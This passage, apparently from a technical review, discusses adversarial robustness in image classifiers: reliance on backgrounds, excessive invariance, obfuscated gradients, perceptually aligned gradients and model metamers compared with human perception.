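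Robust networks are less accurate to begin with, and that alone might make them rely more on backgrounds. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on two further test sets with accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole images, which leaves the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy across all the networks, but on ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the robust ones.

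ObjectNet also changes how the objects look, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of backgrounds. Weaker networks might also lose a larger share of their accuracy on any harder test. Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks with similar clean accuracy gives better evidence. For example, the ResNet50s with the largest perturbation budgets scored 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞) on ImageNet. Since the ℓ2 networks relied on backgrounds more consistently, lower accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

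Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the drops in accuracy. As the ℓ2 training budget rose, the networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. With ℓ∞ training, this happened on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all thousand ImageNet classes. They conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are a thousand classes, because a smaller change is enough to make a background suggest the wrong class, but they did not measure that scale.

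Five other architectures with ℓ2 training gave the same results as the ResNets. However, some ℓ∞ networks with a wider ResNet50 architecture had a smaller background gap than the ordinary network. The theory explains how ℓ∞ training could leave reliance on a spurious feature unchanged, but not how it could reduce that reliance. The common robustness benchmarks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use ℓ∞ budgets, so a good score on them is weak evidence for or against reliance on backgrounds.

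### A planted cue that raises robust accuracy

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues planted a spurious feature in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet18s on it with standard training. They tinted most images of the first five classes red and most images of the other five green, by adding 0.25 to one color channel on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining images got the opposite tint. The share of images with the usual tint ranged from 95% in the strongest version to 50% in the weakest, where the tint carried no information about the class.

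The networks were then attacked on test images with the same tints. Robust accuracy rose with the strength of the link between tint and class. The gap in accuracy between the strongest and weakest versions was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This may be because the tint is about 64/255, so an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could remove only an eighth of it.

Changing the brightness of the images instead of their color had a similar effect, as did adding informative backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images with either same-class or random backgrounds, and attacked each network on the kind of images it had trained on. Same-class backgrounds raised robust accuracy for every network, and in nearly all cases by more than they raised clean accuracy.

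For cues like these, a successful attack can be evidence against a shortcut. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks succeed on 60% of images for models with a planted cue and on 70% for models without it. A successful attack would then lower the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 46%.

The networks in this experiment learned from a cue that was still present during the test, as a hospital's markers would be in images from the same hospital. Robust accuracy on such images measures how well the cue withstands small changes, but not how accurate the networks would be without it.

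### Later evidence for and against the tradeoff

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data in a single step, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

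The outcome depended on how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how well each feature separated the two classes. With a moderate correlation, small ℓ∞ perturbations improved test performance across a broad range of conditions. With a very strong correlation, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better. If the spurious feature separated them better, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce test performance.

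To see why separation matters, suppose the core feature averages 3 in the positive class, the spurious one averages 1, and both have the same spread. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 reduces the core feature's average by a sixth and the spurious feature's by half, which pushes the second classifier toward the core feature. If the averages are swapped, the perturbation favors the spurious feature, which agrees with the scale condition of Moayeri and colleagues.

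The results therefore limit the tradeoff for ℓ∞ training but do not eliminate it, and they show no comparable exception for ℓ2. They come from linear classifiers and artificial data. The researchers found similar patterns when they perturbed the data at every training step, but they note that nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real images are.

Evidence from ImageNet supports the narrower point that shortcuts can survive attacks. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for classes that a network can recognize from a small part of an image's frequency spectrum. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and their method searches for about 5% of these patterns that are enough to identify the class. The selected patterns are mostly textures. In the most extreme case, a ResNet18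 recognized 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens but 94% of pictures that had only the selected frequencies.

All four networks tested resisted an attack at 4/255 better on shortcut classes than on other classes, and the network with the most shortcuts was the most robust. But on cartoons, paintings and toys, which lack the usual textures, the networks did worse on the shortcut classes. The attack therefore did not reveal that these classes were more vulnerable to a change of style.

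The attack took a single gradient step, so a stronger one might have reduced the advantage. The networks were also more accurate on these classes before the attack, which probably explains part of the difference. Texture may be a good way to recognize a window screen, so the label "shortcut" fits some of these classes better than others.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training improved results on shifted data. This is compatible with the work on spurious features, since a shift can leave a particular spurious correlation intact, as the corruptions in ImageNet-C do.

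### Models that ignore changes they should notice

An ordinary attack searches for input changes that alter the model's answer but not the correct one. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after a change that does alter the correct one. Researchers call this excessive invariance, and an attack that searches only for changed answers can't find it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the problem with a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers of the same length, from which it can reconstruct the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures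 looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, similar to that of a ResNet18, and a gradient-based search found pictures with nearly matching scores for an ordinary ResNet152 too. (Such pictures are a kind of model metamer, an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one.)

They attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label even if it uses one sufficiently predictive feature and ignores everything else in the image that bears on the label. To test this, they added a cue to the MNIST digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. They then removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

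| Planted cue | Error of a ResNet | Error of the reversible network | Error of the reversible network with a modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel, removed for the test | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture, random for the test | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

All of these networks had less than 1% error on the training images. The ResNet's 87.8% error is close to the 90% expected from guessing, although the digits remained legible. The modified loss trains a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the network ignores, and penalizes the network when that classifier succeeds. This pushes information about the digit into the class scores, but the error remained large.

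Whether an attack would expose the pixel cue depends on the norm. An attacker who may change any two pixels completely could erase the code for one digit and write the code for another. But if the code is a white pixel on black, an attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget could only make that pixel slightly grayer.

### The tradeoff between sensitivity and invariance

Making a model robust to small perturbations can make it more likely to ignore meaningful changes to its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained why and measured the effect with human judges.

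One of their examples starts with a handwritten 3. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels moves part of the upper stroke, so people now see a 5. An excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3. This counts as a success by the usual measure because the classification did not change, but it is now wrong.

More generally, each image lies at some distance $\varepsilon^*$ from the nearest image with a different correct answer. Pixel norms do not match human perception, so some changes larger than $\varepsilon^*$ leave the correct answer the same. A model trained to resist changes only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may still fail on these. A model trained to resist larger changes must give the same answer to the image and its nearest neighbor from another class, so it gets at least one of them wrong. No limit on the size of changes avoids both problems, but a distance that matched human judgment would.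 Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because giving each image the label of its nearest labeled neighbor would then classify every image correctly.

To find such examples automatically, they took an MNIST digit and searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the digit to look more like that image, within the budget. For attacks that limit the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), they grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and applied only some of the clusters, to keep the change small. They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people labeled the results.

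With the ℓ0 norm, the automatic attack changed the label that people gave to 55 of 100 digits, and successful attacks altered about 26 pixels on average. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it changed the label for 37 of 100. Manual editing changed the label for 88%. The next table shows how often three models agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed.

| Type of change | Ordinary network | Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks (0.3) | Network trained against ℓ2 attacks (2) |
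|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

All three models agreed with people on 99% of the unmodified digits. Some of the changes exceed the training budget or use a different norm, and the sets of digits are small. But a series of networks trained with increasing budgets showed the same trend. Even those trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 did worse on the modified digits than an undefended network.

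A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not help if the perturbation budget is too large. One model was proven to give answers on at least 87% of the test set that were correct and would stay the same under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

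The ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models could resist such large changes. They expect the problem to appear on other datasets as robustness improves, and they cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Their results do not show that the usual budgets change the correct answer on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

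Their theoretical model is more directly relevant to shortcuts because it also applies at reasonable perturbation budgets. A core feature, either +0.5 or −0.5, determines the correct answer. A spurious feature, either +1 or −1, has the same sign as the core feature only 50.5% of the time in the wider world. But dataset builders select and tidy their examples, which can strengthen accidental correlations. Suppose the two features agree in 99% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature then has a robust accuracy of 99% on that data, even when the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99.

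At a budget of 0.4, no permitted change alters the correct answer, so the test is fair. The classifier still passes it without using the core feature, and outside the dataset it does little better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a real example from MNIST. The number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

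If developers know which features should not matter, they can vary them during training. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network. To find the remaining errors, someone must judge the correct answer after each change, so testing for invariance is slower than running an ordinary attack.

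### Attacks that fail for lack of a useful gradient

An attack can also fail because the gradient that guides it is uninformative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were misleading or unusable. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

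One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten bits, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually flips no bits, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. The defense's designers tested their CIFAR-10 network with an attack adapted to the encoding, and the network kept 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

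Other defenses change the input at random before classifying it, for example by resizing and padding an image. An attack based on the gradient for one random version may fail on the next. Attackers can solve this by averaging the gradient over many versions, which reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defense from 32.8% to 0%. A third group of defenses passes the input through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Attackers can then approximate the chain or search over a different set of variables.

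Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for such reasons:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradient work better than attacks with it.
- The success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
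- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. In a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the designers' direct attack but only 67% when perturbations came from another network. The improved attack reduced accuracy to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training passed all five checks, and the new attacks did not reduce its reported robustness.

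Passing the checks does not prove that the attack works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs miss some cases, although researchers had begun to treat their absence as sufficient. The problem can also arise without a defense, as it did in the overconfident networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on robustified images.

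Overconfidence could also have contributed to the result with tinted CIFAR-10 images. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, and an easy cue may have made them more confident and their gradients less useful to an attacker. This is less of a concern for the ImageNet-9 experiment, which also used adversarially trained networks. Testing the tinted-image networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradient, would show how much of their extra robustness is real.

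## Why people can read the gradients of robust models

The gradient that guides an attack can also be displayed as a picture, in which the largest values mark the pixels that affect the loss most. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, with no processing beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other features that people notice for adversarially trained ones. Researchers call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned. These gradients gave rise to the claim that robust models use human-like features.

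Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training, such as an ℓ2 budget of 40 instead of 1 on restricted ImageNet. Attacks on an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original image, while attacks on a robust network often produced an image that looked like another class. This makes it less likely that the robust networks only hid their gradients from the attacker, since following a useless gradient would be unlikely to produce a recognizable animal. The researchers judged the images by eye, without a panel of participants, and described the experiments as exploratory.

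### Drawing with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust ResNet-50 to generate images. For each class $y$, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images and drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from it. They then used projected gradient descent to lower the loss for that class:

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

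On ImageNet, 60 steps with a budget of 40 produced varied, recognizable objects in randomly selected results, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. Its pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But this score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues suspect that their pictures partly fooled that classifier, as transferred adversarial examples would. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. The starting images also carry the typical colors and rough layout of the class, so not everything that viewers recognized came from the classifier.

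In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one image until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of a second image, as in the robustifying procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. With an ordinary network, the altered image usually still looked like the first one, so two images that looked nothing alike had nearly the same activations. With a robust network, the altered image came to resemble the second one, even if the second belonged to a class missing from the training data. Matching the activations closely required changes much larger than the training budget, so the effect extends well beyond the small region that adversarial training covers.

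Engstrom and colleagues also tried feature visualization, which searches for an input that maximizes a single activation. For robust networks, the search added the same recognizable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, to different starting images. The test images that produced the largest activation also contained that pattern. For ordinary networks, the results mostly looked meaningless. Earlier researchers got clearer pictures from ordinary networks by penalizing unnatural-looking results, but this can suppress features that the network uses.

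Randomized smoothing, like adversarial training, can give a classifier readable gradients, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* The method makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also found readable gradients in adversarially trained face-recognition models, where they trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

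### Gradients and the difference between class averages

Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem about readable gradients in their setting of two normally distributed classes. The classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best ordinary classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Its gradient therefore points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which can differ greatly in direction from $\mu$, the line between the class means.

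Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget leaves the means unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ shrinks as the budget grows. This is the shift toward more even variances described earlier. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible means: the largest angle between the gradient and the line between the means is smaller for the robust classifier.

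The earlier example with a wide and a narrow measurement shows how large the effect is. Its means are $\pm(1, 0.1)$ and its variances are 1 and 0.0025. The table gives the formula's results for $1/\lambda$ set to 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.1.

| Typical size of the attack | Variances the classifier uses (wide, narrow) | Weight of narrow relative to wide | Angle between gradient and line between means |
|---|---|---|---|
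| No attack | 1, 0.0025 | 40 | 83° |
| 0.03 | 1.00, 0.0065 | 15 | 81° |
| 0.08 | 1.02, 0.016 | 6.2 | 75° |
| 0.31 | 1.19, 0.117 | 1.0 | 40° |

The ordinary gradient is almost perpendicular to the line between the means, and adversarial training turns it toward that line. (The theorem guarantees the formula only for small budgets, so the last two rows are extrapolations.) If the measurements were pixels, the robust gradient would look more like the difference between the average images of the two classes, which a person might well recognize. But that difference can include the background as well as the object, such as the color of the ground when one class consists of cows on grass and the other of camels on sand.

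With an ℓ∞ budget, another effect also makes the pictures cleaner. A small attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so adversarial training penalizes this sum. Penalties of this form tend to push many entries toward zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops a theory of this effect and confirms in experiments that adversarial training lowers the sum. The penalty explains why few pixels stand out, but it doesn't explain why those pixels belong to the object.

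### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A small change along the surface, such as making an ear slightly longer, produces another natural image, while adding static moves the image off the surface. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes readable gradients to robustness against changes that move an image off the surface.

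They split small random noise $u$, and the gradient of the model's output $f$, into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it ("off"). As the noise becomes very small,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\to\;\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A model that hardly reacts to off-surface noise therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface, and vice versa. If the surface for CIFAR-10 had 100 dimensions (an invented figure), a random gradient would have about 97% of its squared length off the surface and would look like static.

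Robust training methods usually penalize sensitivity in all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why they should reduce it less along the surface than off it. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a classifier has to react to some changes along the surface to distinguish the classes. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, whereas reducing off-surface sensitivity does not affect accuracy on natural images. They argue for this explanation but do not prove it for deep networks.

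Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support it. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how strongly ResNet18s reacted to noise along the surface and off it. With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more to off-surface noise. Stronger robust training at first reduced only this reaction. Beyond a certain point it reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply.

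To measure readability, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. A network can thus become so insensitive to changes in the image that its gradients become less readable, which fits the earlier evidence of excessive invariance. The comparison relies on the diffusion model as a stand-in for an ideal classifier, because the gradients of an ideal classifier are unavailable.

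Readable gradients also don't mean that a robust model has learned the whole structure of natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that the network assigns to each class. The overlap was consistent with chance for ordinary networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

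### Training for readable gradients directly

If readability were only a side effect of robust training, producing it in another way should not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training on any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the gradient of each class score $f_c$ for pointing in a chosen readable direction $g(x,c)$:

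$$L(x,y)+\beta\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody knows the correct readable direction, so they tried several. Three of them point from the image toward a representative of class $c$: an arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the most similar image of that class from a limited sample. The fourth, computed with a diffusion model, is the change that would make the image more typical of class $c$ minus the change that would make it more natural in general. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

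| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients toward one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients toward the most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
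| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every version made the network much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. These scores come from AutoAttack, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the gain in robustness. Weighting the added term more heavily made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. At twice the ℓ2 budget, the network trained with diffusion gradients had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the one adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations.

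The method did even better where adversarial training struggles. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, diffusion gradients gave 65.96% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.02% and 42.99%. Adding the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

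So the connection between robustness and readable gradients runs in both directions. The result for one image per class is the most relevant to shortcuts. Gradients that point toward an arbitrary photograph of a ship also point toward its background, such as water and sky. These gradients still gave the network almost as much ℓ2 robustness as gradients toward the class average. The gain in robustness therefore doesn't require gradients that isolate the features that define the class.

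### Readable gradients that reveal a shortcut

Santurkar and colleagues came across a readable shortcut while turning pictures of zebras into horses. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two animals and altered each zebra picture to raise its "horse" score. This generally gave plausible results with an ℓ2-robust classifier, but not with an ℓ∞-robust one, which appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. People can easily recognize blue sky, but it is irrelevant to whether an animal is a horse. They explain that a classifier may learn little about the animals if the task is easy enough to solve from backgrounds, and they recommend richer training data.

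In this case the ℓ∞ classifier relied on the background, whereas Moayeri and colleagues found background reliance more consistently in ℓ2-trained networks. One pair of classes isn't enough to refute that pattern, but together the two findings show that neither norm guarantees that a classifier will learn the intended rule.

The theory of Srinivas and colleagues allows for this outcome. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the signal. In a test with MNIST digits, they added a letter "A" unrelated to the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But if the letter had predicted the digit, it would have been part of the signal, as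 grass would be in a dataset where cows usually stand on it. Srinivas and colleagues assume varied backgrounds in their example of cats and dogs, but they note that backgrounds can carry information about the class in datasets with many classes.

A noisy gradient isn't proof of a shortcut either. The classifier in the earlier example, which identifies birds by ultraviolet light, could have an unreadable gradient and still follow an acceptable rule. Some gradients also reveal little about how a classifier decides. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but none of the predicted probabilities. It also leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged,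 which is the kind Tsipras and colleagues displayed, so anyone who inspects a gradient for shortcuts needs to know whether it is the gradient of a class score or of the loss.

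## How robust models compare with human observers

Readable gradients suggested that robust models use the same features as people, but researchers judged most of that evidence by eye. Several groups have since measured how closely the models match primate vision, either by showing images to human participants or by comparing networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The intended rule for classifying everyday objects is usually close to the one people follow, so if robust models classified images as people do, resistance to attack would be evidence that a model had learned the intended rule rather than a shortcut.

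### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, examined which differences between images a network ignores. They did this with model metamers. To make one, they chose a stage of the network, recorded its activations for a photograph, and adjusted an image of white noise by gradient descent until its activations matched. If $g$ gives the activations at that stage, $x$ is the photograph and $x'$ is the metamer, the search minimizes

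$$\frac{\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

This formula doesn't require $x'$ to look natural or stay close to the photograph. In a network without feedback, all later stages depend only on the matched stage, so their activations match too. Feather and colleagues counted a search as successful only if the activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training images and the network gave the metamer the same class as the photograph.

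A person who ignored the same differences as the network would recognize the metamer of a dog photograph as a dog. Participants saw an image followed by a noise mask and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. Across five standard ImageNet networks, the 22 participants recognized fewer metamers at each successive network stage and were close to chance at the last stages. Many metamers from the late stages looked like noise.

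The same happened with five networks trained on larger datasets, with self-supervised networks, and with networks trained to rely less on texture. It also happened with sound. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and tried to identify the middle word from 793 options. They did much worse on metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks.

Feather and colleagues tested ResNet50s and AlexNets (an older, simpler image network) with 20 participants for each architecture, and found that all the adversarially trained versions had more recognizable metamers than the ordinary ones. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. A penalty that made the images smoother also made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognize, but it helped less than adversarial training did. People still recognized late-stage metamers from robust networks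 less well than natural images. The 16-way task also makes the networks look better than they are, because people can beat chance on badly distorted images.

### Robustness without recognizable metamers

Something about adversarial training seems to make a model's metamers more recognizable, but it doesn't seem to be the degree of robustness the training produces. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between robustness and metamer recognizability, but this came mostly from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

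Two variants of AlexNet are another example. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents the false patterns that coarse sampling can create. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modeled on the primate primary visual cortex and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than an ordinary AlexNet, but 20 participants recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's. The difference was largest at intermediate stages and small at the last ones.

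Robustness and recognizability can come apart because they concern opposite errors. An unrecognizable metamer is a sign of excessive invariance, which ordinary attacks miss.

Most late-stage metamers of ordinary networks were unrecognizable to other networks as well. Across 219 stages of vision models, people's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with recognition by other models. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. This makes unrecognizable metamers poor evidence of a shortcut. If many networks had learned to identify cows by grass, a cow metamer would presumably contain something like grass, and the other networks would recognize it even if people did not. Recognizability also did not correlate significantly with accuracy on two benchmarks of altered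 images, such as noisy photographs and line drawings, so it did not predict which models would fail when conditions changed.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of individual networks by matching several networks at once. Their search took ten steps on one network before moving to the next, and cycled through the set for 40,000 steps. It matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. At the deepest layer, single networks produced unrecognizable images, while a set of four ordinary convolutional networks produced recognizable ones without any adversarial training. Other networks classified the late-stage ensemble metamers correctly about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

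A set of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks recognized poorly. Lukas and colleagues used about 25 other networks and several image-quality formulas to evaluate the images, instead of human participants. The correlation Feather and colleagues found gives some support for this substitution, but people might recognize the transformer images better than the networks did.

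### How the search for metamers affects the verdict

Metamers of the same network can look very different depending on the search. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, added a second term to the loss:

$$\frac{\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}+\lambda R(x')$$

The plain search leaves out $R$, as Feather and colleagues did. A "human-leaning" $R$ penalizes fine detail, so the result looks smoother and more like a photograph. An adversarial $R$ favors images with a high LPIPS distance from the photograph. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

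For the plain search, three online workers judged 100 images per network, deciding whether each metamer looked more like the matching photograph or the random noise from which the search started. Nanda and colleagues also scored all three searches automatically, using LPIPS instead of human judgments. The table gives the percentage of metamers judged closer to the photograph for CIFAR-10 networks. The first four networks are adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

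| Network | Robust accuracy | People, plain search | LPIPS, plain | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.9% | 96.0% | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| VGG16 | 48.4% | 38.8% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| InceptionV3 | 51.0% | 82.0% | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 52.9% | 98.7% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |

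The four robust networks differ by less than five percentage points in robust accuracy but by 60 points in the human judgments, so architecture matters a great deal. The choice of search also matters, since the human-leaning search makes even the ordinary network look partly similar to people, while the adversarial search brings every network's score close to zero. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend the plain search for comparing models.

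The near-zero scores suggest that robust networks still treat some very different-looking images as the same. However, LPIPS was the only measure of how different these images look, and the search deliberately raised the LPIPS distance, so the measure may somewhat overstate the difference. The high human scores also need some caution. On ImageNet, people matched 99.5% of a robust ResNet50's metamers to the photograph, but an image with roughly the right colors already looks more like a photograph than random noise does. Participants in Feather and colleagues' study had the harder task of naming the object.

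### Images that divide robust models

Reznik and colleagues tested robust models on images made to divide them, known as controversial stimuli. They took two ImageNet classifiers and two classes, $A$ and $B$, and searched for an image $x$ with a low value of

$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

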